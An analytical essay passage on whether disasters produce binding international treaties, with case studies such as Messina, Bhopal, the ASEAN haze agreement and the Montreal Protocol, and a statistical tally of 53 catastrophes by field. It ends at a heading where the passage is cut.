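A new treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, so adoption is a poor measure of success. Some treaties never get enough ratifications to enter into force. The 1914 safety convention that followed the *Titanic* disaster did not, and the Pandemic Agreement may not either. Other treaties take effect without the states that cause most of the harm. Some are thin, meaning they require little beyond what their parties already did, and this criticism also applies to parts of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

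| Treaty | Disaster behind it | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Relief Union, 1927 | Messina earthquake, 1908 | December 1932 | 17 on paper, inactive |
| ILO Convention 174, 1993 | Bhopal, 1984 | January 1997 | 19 |
| HNS Convention, 1996, revised 2010 | No single disaster | Due November 2027 | 13 |
| Basel liability protocol, 1999 | Toxic waste scandals, 1986–88 | No | 12 of the 20 needed |
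| ASEAN haze agreement, 2002 | Forest fires, 1997–98 | November 2003 | 10 by 2015 |
| Kyiv Protocol, 2003 | Baia Mare, 2000 | No | 1 of the 16 needed |

### A relief fund without its largest donor

On 28 December 1908 an earthquake destroyed Messina and Reggio Calabria in southern Italy. Schemper (2019), in *Writing the History of “Natural” Disasters*, puts the deaths at 80,000 to 120,000. In 1921 Giovanni Ciraolo, a senator who led the Italian Red Cross, proposed a permanent organisation through which governments would help one another after such disasters. In July 1927 states adopted a convention creating the International Relief Union, and the convention took effect in 1932.

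The union had almost no money. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *International Union to Relieve Stricken Populations Meets in Geneva* (1928), it could start work only after at least twelve states had joined and taken 600 shares between them, at 700 francs each. That comes to 420,000 Swiss francs, or about $81,000 at the time. The United States alone had given Japan more than $20 million in cash, supplies and military help after the 1923 earthquake, according to Irwin's *Connected by Calamity* (2017).

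The United States fiercely opposed the union and never joined. It already had the American Red Cross, one of whose leaders called disaster relief "primarily a national responsibility". The news report *Relief Funds* records that in May 1928 a minister told Parliament Britain would sign only if practically all members of the League of Nations accepted the scheme.

According to Valencia-Ospina's *Preliminary report on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2008), the union contributed to relief only twice. When an earthquake devastated six provinces of Chile in January 1939, its officers saw little basis for an appeal to members, because Chile had not joined. The United Nations took over the union's assets in 1967, but nobody formally ended the convention, which in 2008 was still technically in force among 17 states. Valencia-Ospina cites a legal explanation, that the convention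 failed because it listed specific duties without settling the general rights and duties behind them, but lack of money seems a better explanation.

### Bhopal and the haze: the wrong members

The International Labour Organization adopted Convention 174 in June 1993, more than eight years after the Bhopal gas leak. It requires employers to identify plants that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and prepare for emergencies. A state that bans a dangerous substance or process must also make its reasons available to importing countries. This rule is directly relevant to Bhopal, which involved an American company operating in India.

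Ratifications by Sweden and Armenia were enough to bring the convention into force in January 1997. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents* listed 19 parties in June 2026. India joined only in 2008, and the United States, China, Germany and Japan are not on the list. Seven of the 19 are members of the European Union, where directives on industrial accidents already imposed similar duties. Bhopal is still in the top outcome class because of the convention, although the convention doesn't bind the United States, where the plant's parent company was based.

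In 1997 and 1998, companies and farmers clearing land in Indonesia started fires that spread in a severe drought, and the smoke covered Singapore and much of Malaysia. Members of the South-East Asian association ASEAN signed an agreement on haze in June 2002. It needed only six countries to ratify it, so it took effect in November 2003 without Indonesia's ratification.

Indonesia's parliament rejected the agreement in 2008 and approved it only in September 2014. Stopping the fires would have raised costs for Indonesian plantations and small farmers, while much of the benefit would have gone to people abroad. Indonesian politicians also complained, fairly, that Malaysian and Singaporean companies owned some of the plantations.

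Even with Indonesia as a member, the agreement has little force. Parties must take steps to prevent and monitor fires, but foreign firefighters need the affected state's consent, and governments settle disputes by negotiation. In 2015, the first year of Indonesia's membership, about 2.6 million hectares burned, though a strong El Niño had dried the forests and made that year a harsh test of the agreement. Singapore had already supplemented the agreement in 2014 with a law allowing it to fine companies whose fires abroad pollute its air.

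### Why liability treaties stall

A liability treaty settles who pays after an accident, how much, and in which courts victims can claim. Three of the six treaties in the table are liability treaties. Two of them have never taken effect, and the third will have taken 31 years to do so. A 1989 convention on dangerous goods carried by road, rail and river and the Council of Europe's 1993 convention on activities dangerous to the environment have also never taken effect. These are well-known failures rather than a full list, but it would be hard to find as many among treaties on notification or safety.

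States adopted the Basel liability protocol in December 1999, after six years of talks. It makes the company that notifies the authorities of a waste shipment, usually the exporter, liable without proof of fault until the disposer takes over the waste. It also requires insurance. The protocol needs 20 ratifications to take effect, and SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation, counts 12. Seven of the parties listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage resulting from Transboundary Movements* are African, and none is European. Ten European states, including France, Switzerland and Britain, signed but did not ratify. The protocol attracted states that expected to receive waste but not those whose companies would have had to buy the insurance.

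Twenty-four states signed the Kyiv Protocol in 2003, after the cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania. The UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* shows only one ratification, in June 2004, by Hungary, which is downstream of the spill site. Romania signed but has not ratified.

The protocol (UNECE, 2003) covers damage only if the accident happened in one member country and the harm was suffered in another, which helps explain why no other country joined after Hungary. Hungary gains nothing until the country upstream joins too, and that country would mostly be accepting claims against its own factories. The European Union also adopted its own environmental liability directive in April 2004, which probably made the protocol seem less urgent to EU members, although the directive does not compensate individuals for injury or lost property.

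Liability treaties have several features that make ratification unattractive:

- The costs fall on companies that know who they are and can lobby against them, while most of the future victims have no idea that they will need the treaty.
- Each country does best if its neighbours join first, so all of them wait.
- Parliaments have to change domestic law on proof, insurance and the powers of courts, which is slow work even where nobody objects.
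- Governments can tell themselves that victims may sue anyway. Some 30,000 people from Abidjan did so in London after the *Probo Koala* dumping, and the trading company Trafigura settled for about £30 million in 2009.

Oil spills were an exception because tanker owners, who would have to pay for the damage, wanted a treaty. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, they risked facing different laws in each coastal country and preferred a single worldwide rule that capped their liability. Factory owners on the Danube faced no comparable risk.

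The convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) extends the compensation system for oil spills to chemicals, liquefied gas and other dangerous cargo. The shipowner's insurance pays first, then a fund financed by the companies that receive such cargo, up to about $360 million for each accident, according to PortCalls' *UN maritime treaty on hazardous cargo liability takes effect Nov 2027*. The 1996 version stalled largely because governments could not work out how to track thousands of chemicals packed in containers. In 2010 states dropped the requirement for receivers of packaged goods to pay into the fund.

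Even then it took sixteen years to meet the conditions for entry into force, which required twelve states, four of them with large fleets, and at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified in April 2026, bringing the total to twelve. Because these neighbours have competing ports, joining together avoided putting any one port at a disadvantage. All twelve states then reported their cargo figures, as HNS Convention (2026) explains, and IMO's *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* gives 29 November 2027 as the starting date. A thirteenth state had joined by the end of June. The convention has often been cited as a treaty that never takes effect, but that description is now out of date.

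### Wide or deep

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a general explanation for thin treaties. It defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had been encouraged that states usually keep their treaties. The paper argues that compliance was easy because the treaties demanded little, and that deeper ones would need stronger enforcement.

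In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each country must find it worthwhile to stay in. In his model, many countries would sustain such a treaty only when cooperation gained them little over acting separately, because larger possible gains also made it more tempting to let others do the work.

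An invented example shows the trade-off. Ten states each spend $1 million a year on preventing accidents that could harm their neighbours. The first would accept a treaty requiring at most $1 million a year, the second at most $2 million, and so on up to $10 million for the tenth. States join if the required amount is within their limit, and those that stay out continue to spend $1 million.

| Required spending | States that join | Extra spending in total |
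|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | $0 |
| $3 million | 8 | $16 million |
| $6 million | 5 | $25 million |
| $9 million | 2 | $16 million |

The treaty that all ten states join achieves nothing, and the one that half of them refuse achieves the most. But the example treats all ten states as equally dangerous. If most accidents happen in the state with a limit of $2 million, the five-member treaty doesn't reduce the main danger. ASEAN had this problem with Indonesia, because a deep agreement among only Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei would have stopped very little smoke.

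Barrett thought a treaty could sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing what states gain from joining. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive. None of the six treaties in the table penalizes non-members on that scale.

### Whether thin treaties deepen later

Defenders of thin treaties argue that they are a start. Once states join, their officials meet regularly, evidence accumulates, and governments that first refused a strict rule may later accept it. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste offers a fairly clean test of this argument, because its parties tried twice to strengthen it, with an export ban in 1995 and a liability protocol in 1999.

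The ban amendment needed 66 ratifications and took effect after 24 years. The liability protocol needs only 20 and is still eight short, so a high threshold can't explain the difference. The European Union already had a similar ban, so its members could ratify the amendment with little extra burden. They had no matching law on liability when they signed the protocol, and ratifying it would have exposed their companies to new claims.

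This partly supports the defenders. Without the convention, developing countries would have had no regular meeting at which to keep demanding a ban. But the stricter rule binds fewer countries than the original treaty. Several rich countries remain outside it, and for many parties it confirmed a policy they had already adopted.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed starting a treaty with a few committed states and admitting others gradually. In their model, such a treaty can end up deeper than one that includes every state from the beginning, because reluctant states are not there to weaken the first text. This approach suits trade or shipping, where outsiders eventually want access, but it is less useful when the reluctant state is the source of the danger.

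### The relief treaty returns

Governments are now trying again to write a worldwide treaty on disaster relief. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 led to a regional agreement among ASEAN's members within seven months, but not to a worldwide one. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2007, and in 2016 it finished 18 draft articles and recommended a convention. The General Assembly decided only in December 2024 to conclude a binding text by the end of 2027, according to the United Nations.

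States and groups of states had made 45 submissions by June 2026 (Platform on Disaster Displacement, 2026). The negotiating conference is due to run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The United Nations has withdrawn the plan to hold it in Manila and is considering a new location.

Batallas's *When Disasters Strike, The World Still Wings It* presents the project as a chance to fulfil the promise of the 1927 union. The hardest question is when a state struck by disaster may refuse foreign help. The draft lets it refuse, though not "arbitrarily", and governments disagree about what that means. Batallas wants a duty to accept help when refusing it would lead to deaths, and offers the 1986 convention on nuclear assistance as a model, though that convention leaves each state free to decide whether to ask for help.

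RSIS's *International Disaster Law* (2026) reports that states have insisted on the right to consent to aid and have rejected any obligation to provide it. A treaty on those terms could attract many members, because neither affected countries nor donors would give up much. The Commission's draft has no clause on entry into force, so negotiators have to decide how many ratifications to require.

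## Whether disasters cause agreements or only set their date

If states adopt the new relief treaty in 2027, a General Assembly decision will have set the date, not a particular earthquake or flood. Most of the agreements described so far followed a particular disaster, but it is less clear what the disaster contributed. It may have created an agreement that would not otherwise exist, or it may have brought forward one whose text, forum and main supporters were already in place, so that states signed in 1989 what they would have signed a few years later anyway.

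### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with American officials and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. He describes three largely separate "streams": officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and somebody has to use it, often a person who has promoted the same proposal for years. A disaster can open a window, but Kingdon found that it rarely gets a subject onto the agenda by itself.

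Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland counts an event as "focusing" only if it is sudden, visible and fairly rare, and if officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Such an event gives an opening to groups that had been losing the argument, if they are organised enough to use it. The community of engineers and scientists pressing for safer buildings was much stronger for earthquakes than for hurricanes.

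Kingdon's theory predicts that agreements adopted after disasters will resemble proposals specialists had already written, and that little will follow where political conditions are unfavourable. Birkland's predicts more law after sudden, public disasters with organised advocates than after slow or hidden ones. Both men studied one national government, whereas a treaty needs favourable political conditions in many countries at once.

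Neither theory establishes what would have happened without the disaster. A proposal can wait indefinitely for a political opening, so even an agreement that is ready to adopt may never be adopted. The United Nations, for example, worked for well over a decade on a code of conduct for multinational companies, then abandoned it.

### Four tests

| Test | Answer if the disaster created the agreement | Answer if it only set the date |
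|---|---|---|
| Was a negotiation already under way? | No | Yes |
| Did a draft exist? | No, or only a much weaker one | Yes, with similar duties |
| Did similar disasters without a draft fail to produce agreements? | No | Yes |
| Did comparable treaties arise with no disaster? | No | Yes |

None of these tests is decisive. An existing draft shows that some officials wanted an agreement, but not that enough governments would have accepted it. If disasters produce agreements only when a draft already exists, then preparation is necessary, but the disaster may be necessary too. Comparable treaties that did not follow a disaster are better evidence that states can reach agreement without one.

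### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine. A year earlier, two other scientists had suggested that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so the two ideas together implied a serious danger, though nobody had yet measured any damage.

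Negotiations were under way long before anyone reported the ozone hole. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, traces the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) work on an agreement to 1977. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require cuts in CFCs. They also asked UNEP to continue negotiating a protocol on controls. British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica that May, according to The Oxford Scientist.

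Only part of a draft existed. The convention was ready, but governments disagreed about controls. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans and wanted others to do the same, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. In November 1986 the American government settled on a freeze followed by cuts, with possible steps of 20%, 50% and 90%. In February 1987 the chairman of the talks thought a cut of no more than 10–20% was feasible in the next decade (Grundmann 2002, *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*). Seven months later, in Montreal, states agreed that industrialised countries would halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1999.

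The ozone hole was a single event, so no one can test whether it would have led to a treaty without an existing draft. The nearest comparison is the 1974 warning, which alarmed the American public and led several countries to restrict spray cans, but no treaty followed for eleven years. The comparison is weak because the 1974 warning rested on theory, while the 1985 paper reported measurements.

Comparisons with other subjects are even harder. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asks why states manage to set up rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that seem similar. Part of the answer for ozone may be the small size of the industry. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, cites a finding that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production.

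On the last test, the Vienna Convention is a comparable treaty that did not follow a disaster. Largely the same governments agreed to it, on the same subject, before anyone had reported the ozone hole, though it required much less of them than the Montreal Protocol did. Some kind of protocol would therefore probably have followed without the hole, but perhaps not one that halved CFC production.

### How much the hole figured in the talks

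Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the Antarctic ozone hole played little part in the Montreal Protocol negotiations. Benedick (2005) writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most of the negotiating countries lay. He called the protocol preventive action, not a response to harmful events. An international panel did not firmly link the hole to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing. Militello also considers the effect of the hole's discovery on the talks negligible.

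Other writers think the ozone hole mattered more. Grundmann argues that it focused policymakers' attention and added urgency, especially because nobody had expected it. In his earlier work, he accepts that the hole had no agreed explanation when states signed, but he thinks public alarm influenced governments more than scientific reports did. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the news as a worldwide sensation, with rumours of blind sheep. American campaigners generated so much publicity in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked Washington to restrain them.

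The evidence on public opinion is weaker than this suggests. Dialogue Earth reports that, some months after the United States signed, fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about ozone, which ranked behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water.

These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Benedick was better placed to know which arguments delegates used in the negotiations than why ministers in other capitals changed the delegates' instructions. A delegate could leave the ozone hole out of the formal case while knowing that people at home had heard of it.

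Industry's change of position mattered at least as much. In 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs backed international limits. American companies had already lost most of their spray-can market to regulation and wanted foreign competitors to face similar rules. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* adds that the American company DuPont was the first to support regulation, and that the market leaders expected to switch to substitutes faster than new rivals in countries such as Mexico, India and China.

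Spray cans could already do without CFCs, since pumps and other propellants had been on sale since the 1970s. For most other uses, Grundmann says, alternatives reached the market only after regulation forced producers to give up CFCs. Popular accounts often overlook this difference and say that substitutes were already available. American officials had likewise expected companies to restart their research only if they foresaw deep cuts.

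Proof of damage had a clearer effect on the controls that followed. In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and later changes extended the controls from eight chemicals to more than ninety.

### Treaties without a disaster of their own

In December 1959 twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, sets aside disputes over territory and lets each party inspect the others' stations. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of Antarctica, and three of those claims overlapped. The worst clash came in 1952, when Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British team at Hope Bay and hurt nobody. Scientists from all twelve countries had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and their governments wanted to keep that arrangement.

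The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there. An American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in July 1962, but the test ban of 1963 already covered such explosions. Much of the Outer Space Treaty repeated principles the UN General Assembly had adopted in 1963.

No recent attack prompted the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the production and storage of biological weapons, whose use states had already outlawed in 1925. Japan had killed many people in China with such weapons during the Second World War, but Britain did not propose the convention until 1968. The United States gave up its own programme the next year, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones. The convention has no inspection system, and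 the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI did not follow an AI disaster either. Negotiations began in 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, and governments adopted the text in May 2024. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but leaves them considerable choice over how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By the middle of 2025, more than a dozen states and the European Union had signed it, but none had ratified it.

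These four examples show that states can write treaties without a disaster, but not how often they do. The treaties also required fairly little of their parties. The three Cold War treaties mostly restricted things that governments did not yet have or no longer much wanted, and the AI convention gives its parties a lot of discretion. A disaster may matter more when a rule is expensive to follow, as it was for tanker owners and CFC producers.

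### Warm years and river treaties

Case histories cannot measure how much a shock changes the chance of an agreement. Candau and Gbandi (2023), in *When Climate Change Determines International Agreements*, tried to measure this for treaties on shared rivers. They studied pairs of countries that share a river basin, using data on 124 countries from 1961 to 2007. Each of their 11,868 observations covers one pair in one year, and the pair signed a water treaty in 5.7% of them.

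The study tests whether a pair was more likely to sign in the year after unusually warm or dry weather in its basin. It compares each pair with itself over time to remove permanent differences between pairs, and it allows for changes affecting a whole year, continent or income group. A rise of one degree Celsius went with an increase of 2.11 percentage points in the chance of signing, which would raise the average from 5.7% to about 7.8%. Less rain also made a treaty more likely. The temperature effect was much larger, at 16.6 points per degree, when the study compared average conditions in 1961–75 with those in 1993–2007.

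This is better evidence than a list of famous cases, because it includes the pairs and years without treaties. Applying it to sudden disasters is another matter:

- Temperature and rainfall change gradually, and the study's results for separate events are less encouraging. Each additional flood on record went with a slightly lower chance of a treaty, and the estimate for droughts was too imprecise to show much.
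- Temperature had no detectable effect on treaties with more than 20 members, the ones most like a worldwide convention.
- A treaty among many countries appears in the data once for each pair, so a single negotiation can count many times. Leaving out Europe, where this happens often, did not change the main result.
- The study counts signatures, and some of these treaties never took effect.

The long-run estimate suggests that warming led to extra treaties, not just earlier ones. But Candau and Gbandi also report, without giving figures, that temperature had no significant effect on the total number of treaties a pair had accumulated. That would fit a change in timing better, so the study doesn't settle which hypothesis is right.

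### Which disasters created law

The hazardous waste dumped at Koko is the clearest case of a disaster that changed at most an agreement's date and some of its terms, since UNEP had ordered the negotiations for the Basel Convention eleven months before officials found the drums. SARS is a less clear case, because the revision of the health regulations had stalled for years and might have stayed stalled without the outbreak. Chernobyl probably created the legal obligation, but most of the wording came from the earlier voluntary guidelines.

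The *Torrey Canyon* and KAL 007 cases best fit the idea that disasters create agreements. When the tanker ran aground in 1967, the maritime organisation did not yet have a legal committee, and France proposed the rule against shooting at airliners only after a Soviet fighter had shot down KAL 007. Governments do not seem to have had a draft of either text beforehand. A disaster can therefore produce law even when no agreement is ready, at least where a standing organisation can take up the work. More often, no agreement is ready when a disaster happens, and the disaster does not lead to one.

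Even a disaster that only changes the date of an agreement can make a great difference. The revised health regulations took effect less than two years before WHO used them to declare its first international emergency, over H1N1 influenza. If SARS had not revived the talks and they had finished three years later, WHO would have faced that pandemic under the old rules, which did not cover influenza.

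The effects of delaying an agreement on CFCs would have lasted for generations. Factories were making roughly a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so around 60% of what escapes in any year is still there fifty years later.

States that delay can also lose the chance to agree at all. The wartime allies agreed on the UN Charter in June 1945 but could not agree on controls for the atomic bomb eighteen months later, although that was also a harder subject.

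## What share of catastrophes led to binding law

Eight of the 53 catastrophes on the severity lists, or 15%, led to worldwide binding law within ten years. Another 15 led only to soft law, and 30 had no specific worldwide result. No catastrophe falls in the stalled-treaty class. COVID-19 would have, because its Pandemic Agreement has not taken effect, but it also led to binding amendments.

In the table, "none yet" and "soft law so far" mean that the ten-year window is still open. The last column shows only binding regional law.

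| Field | Event | Year | Worldwide outcome | Regional outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Chalk River | 1952 | None | None |
| Nuclear | Kyshtym | 1957 | None | None |
| Nuclear | Windscale | 1957 | None | None |
| Nuclear | Three Mile Island | 1979 | Soft law | None |
| Nuclear | Chernobyl | 1986 | New treaty | None |
| Nuclear | Goiânia | 1987 | None | None |
| Nuclear | Fukushima | 2011 | Soft law | Amendment |
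| Tankers | *Torrey Canyon* | 1967 | New treaty | None |
| Tankers | *Sea Star* | 1972 | None | None |
| Tankers | *Amoco Cadiz* | 1978 | Amendment | None |
| Tankers | *Atlantic Empress* | 1979 | None | None |
| Tankers | *Irenes Serenade* | 1980 | None | None |
| Tankers | *Castillo de Bellver* | 1983 | None | None |
| Tankers | *Odyssey* | 1988 | None | None |
| Tankers | *ABT Summer* | 1991 | None | None |
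| Tankers | *Haven* | 1991 | None | None |
| Tankers | *Sanchi* | 2018 | None yet | None |
| Outbreaks | SARS | 2003 | Amendment | None |
| Outbreaks | H1N1 influenza | 2009 | Soft law | None |
| Outbreaks | Polio | 2014 | None | None |
| Outbreaks | Ebola, West Africa | 2014 | Soft law | None |
| Outbreaks | Zika | 2016 | None | None |
| Outbreaks | Ebola, eastern Congo | 2019 | None yet | None |
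| Outbreaks | COVID-19 | 2020 | Amendment | None |
| Outbreaks | Mpox | 2022 | None yet | None |
| Outbreaks | Mpox, new variant | 2024 | None yet | None |
| Outbreaks | Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 2026 | None yet | None |
| Chemicals | Minamata | 1956 | None | None |
| Chemicals | Seveso | 1976 | None | Directive |
| Chemicals | Bhopal | 1984 | New treaty | Amendment |
| Chemicals | Sandoz | 1986 | None | New treaty |
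| Chemicals | Koko and *Khian Sea* | 1986–88 | New treaty | New treaty |
| Chemicals | Baia Mare | 2000 | None | Directives |
| Chemicals | *Probo Koala* | 2006 | Soft law | None |
| Finance | Herstatt | 1974 | Soft law | None |
| Finance | Latin American debt | 1982 | Soft law | None |
| Finance | Asian crisis | 1997–98 | Soft law | New agreements |
| Finance | Global crisis | 2007–09 | Soft law | Regulation |
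| Finance | Euro crisis | 2010–12 | None | New treaties |
| Finance | Bank failures | 2023 | None yet | None |
| Airliners | Libyan Arab 114 | 1973 | None | None |
| Airliners | KAL 007 | 1983 | Amendment | None |
| Airliners | Iran Air 655 | 1988 | Soft law | None |
| Airliners | MH17 | 2014 | Soft law | None |
| Airliners | PS752 | 2020 | Soft law so far | None |
| Satellites | Fengyun-1C | 2007 | Soft law | None |
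| Satellites | Iridium–Cosmos | 2009 | Soft law | None |
| Satellites | Cosmos 1408 | 2021 | Soft law so far | None |
| Cyberattacks | Estonia | 2007 | None | None |
| Cyberattacks | Stuxnet | 2010 | None | None |
| Cyberattacks | WannaCry | 2017 | None yet | Regulation |
| Cyberattacks | NotPetya | 2017 | None yet | Regulation |
| Cyberattacks | SolarWinds | 2020 | None yet | None |

No two of the eight successes share a text, so a single negotiation has not inflated the worldwide figure.

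### Shares by field

| Field | Events | New treaty | Amendment | Soft law only | None | Binding share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7 | 1 (14%) | 0 | 2 (29%) | 4 (57%) | 14% | 3–51% |
| Tankers | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 0 | 8 (80%) | 20% | 6–51% |
| Outbreaks | 10 | 0 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) | 20% | 6–51% |
| Chemicals | 7 | 2 (29%) | 0 | 1 (14%) | 4 (57%) | 29% | 8–64% |
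| Finance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 (67%) | 2 (33%) | 0% | 0–39% |
| Airliners | 5 | 0 | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) | 20% | 4–62% |
| Satellites | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (100%) | 0 | 0% | 0–56% |
| Cyberattacks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (100%) | 0% | 0–43% |
| All | 53 | 4 (8%) | 4 (8%) | 15 (28%) | 30 (57%) | 15% | 8–27% |

The pooled share of 15% weights every event equally, so the ten tanker spills affect it more than the three satellite break-ups do. Averaging the eight fields' shares instead gives 13%. The two figures are close, so the fields with the most events are not responsible for the result.

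### How uncertain the shares are

The last column uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of events and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nuclear accidents, *p* is 1/7, or 0.143, and *n* is 7.

1. The first two terms give 0.143 + 3.84/14 = 0.417.
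2. The square root is √(0.0175 + 0.0196) = 0.193, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.377.
3. The divisor is 1 + 3.84/7 = 1.549.
4. The lower end is (0.417 − 0.377) ÷ 1.549, or about 3%, and the upper end is (0.417 + 0.377) ÷ 1.549, or about 51%.

This interval is wide because there have been only seven nuclear accidents rated level 5 or higher, all of which are on the list. The underlying chance that such an accident leads to a treaty could be anywhere from one in thirty to one in two. The intervals for all eight fields overlap, so the table cannot show that chemical disasters really produce more law than cyberattacks.

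The pooled interval of 8% to 27% is probably too narrow. The formula treats the 53 events as independent, but events in the same field involve many of the same governments, industries and organisations. If the United Nations' space committee cannot agree on a binding rule after one satellite break-up, it will probably fail after the next one for the same reasons. The second failure therefore adds less information than a failure in an unrelated field would.

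If the correlation between two events in the same field were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, a rough correction would widen the interval to between 6% and 34%. The fields average 6.6 events each, so the correction divides the 53 events by 1 + (6.6 − 1) × 0.2, or about 2.1, which leaves the equivalent of 25 independent events.

Eight short lists are not enough to measure the real correlation. The fields' shares differ slightly less than expected by chance. The correlation can also be negative, since a treaty after one disaster may leave governments less to write after the next, as happened between Chernobyl and Fukushima.

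### Other ways of counting

| Choice | Events with binding law | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 8 of 53 | 15% |
| Only events whose ten-year window has closed | 7 of 41 | 17% |
| Only new treaties in force | 4 of 53 | 8% |
| Without thin texts | 4 to 6 of 53 | 8–11% |
| Twenty-year window | 8 to 11 of 53 | 15–21% |
| Regional law included | 17 of 53 | 32% |
| Famous cases added | 18 of 70 | 26% |
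| Every doubtful classification moved up | 15 of 53 | 28% |

Which texts are thin is a matter of judgement. The two clearest are the ILO convention linked to Bhopal, which has few parties, and the ban on shooting at airliners, which most governments thought was already law. A stricter reader could also exclude the Chernobyl conventions and the amendments to the health regulations that followed COVID-19. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* gives some support to the stricter count. It found exceptions only for trade and financial law and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms, and neither the Chernobyl conventions nor the health regulations provide penalties.

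Extending the window to twenty years adds no certain case. It would link the *Amoco Cadiz* to the 1989 Salvage Convention, but that event already counts because of the steering rules that followed it. Three other events could qualify if negotiators cited them as reasons in their papers: Three Mile Island for the 1994 convention on nuclear safety, Seveso for the Basel Convention, and the Libyan airliner for the 1984 ban. The longer window is also harder to use because twenty years have not yet passed since 24 of the 53 events.

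Including regional law has the largest effect, doubling the share to 32% (17 events). That figure is a minimum, because the tanker and outbreak lists record only worldwide results. In eight of the nine additional cases, the states that made the law were wholly or mainly European. The IEADB, a database of international environmental agreements, leaves out European Union directives. Excluding all European Union legislation here would reduce the count to 11 events, or 21%.

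The famous cases are 17 events that come up in histories of these fields but are not on the severity lists. Ten led to binding law:

- the *Castle Bravo* test and the Cuban missile crisis
- the 1976–77 tanker accidents, *Exxon Valdez*, *Erika* and *Prestige*
- the 1892 cholera epidemic
- the Lockerbie bombing and the loss of MH370
- the ozone hole

The other seven did not: the *Titanic*, *Deepwater Horizon*, AIDS, Cosmos 954 and the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Therefore, 59% of the famous cases led to binding law, about four times the rate on the severity lists.

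Errors in classifying events could affect the share as much as the small number of events does. For seven events, a plausible binding text exists, but either the evidence linking it to the event is missing or the text has not yet taken effect. These are Goiânia, the West African Ebola epidemic, the *Probo Koala*, MH17, PS752, the Latin American debt crisis and the global financial crisis. If all seven were counted as having led to binding law, the share would nearly double.

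The share also depends on the severity cut-off. ITOPF counts 480 tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes between 1970 and 2025. Four of them, less than 1%, are known to have each led on its own to worldwide binding law. The true number may be higher, but outsiders cannot use ITOPF's database to check the rest because ITOPF does not release the names of individual incidents. Lowering the nuclear cut-off to level 4 would add at least a dozen accidents with no known treaty and reduce the nuclear share to about 5%.

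None of these figures covers disasters that weaken existing law. In an example Young gives, the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending an agreement on North Pacific fur seals. Many people attributed the refusal to a sharp fall in seal numbers and to campaigners' belief that the agreement could not deal with it.

Under every choice in the table, most catastrophes did not lead to binding law. Including regional law, famous cases and a twenty-year window together raises the share to at most 31 of 70, or 44%. It passes half, at 37 of 70, only if every doubtful classification is also upgraded. The exact percentage and the ranking of the fields are much less certain. Finance, for example, goes from no successes to three in six when regional law counts.

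### Earlier counts

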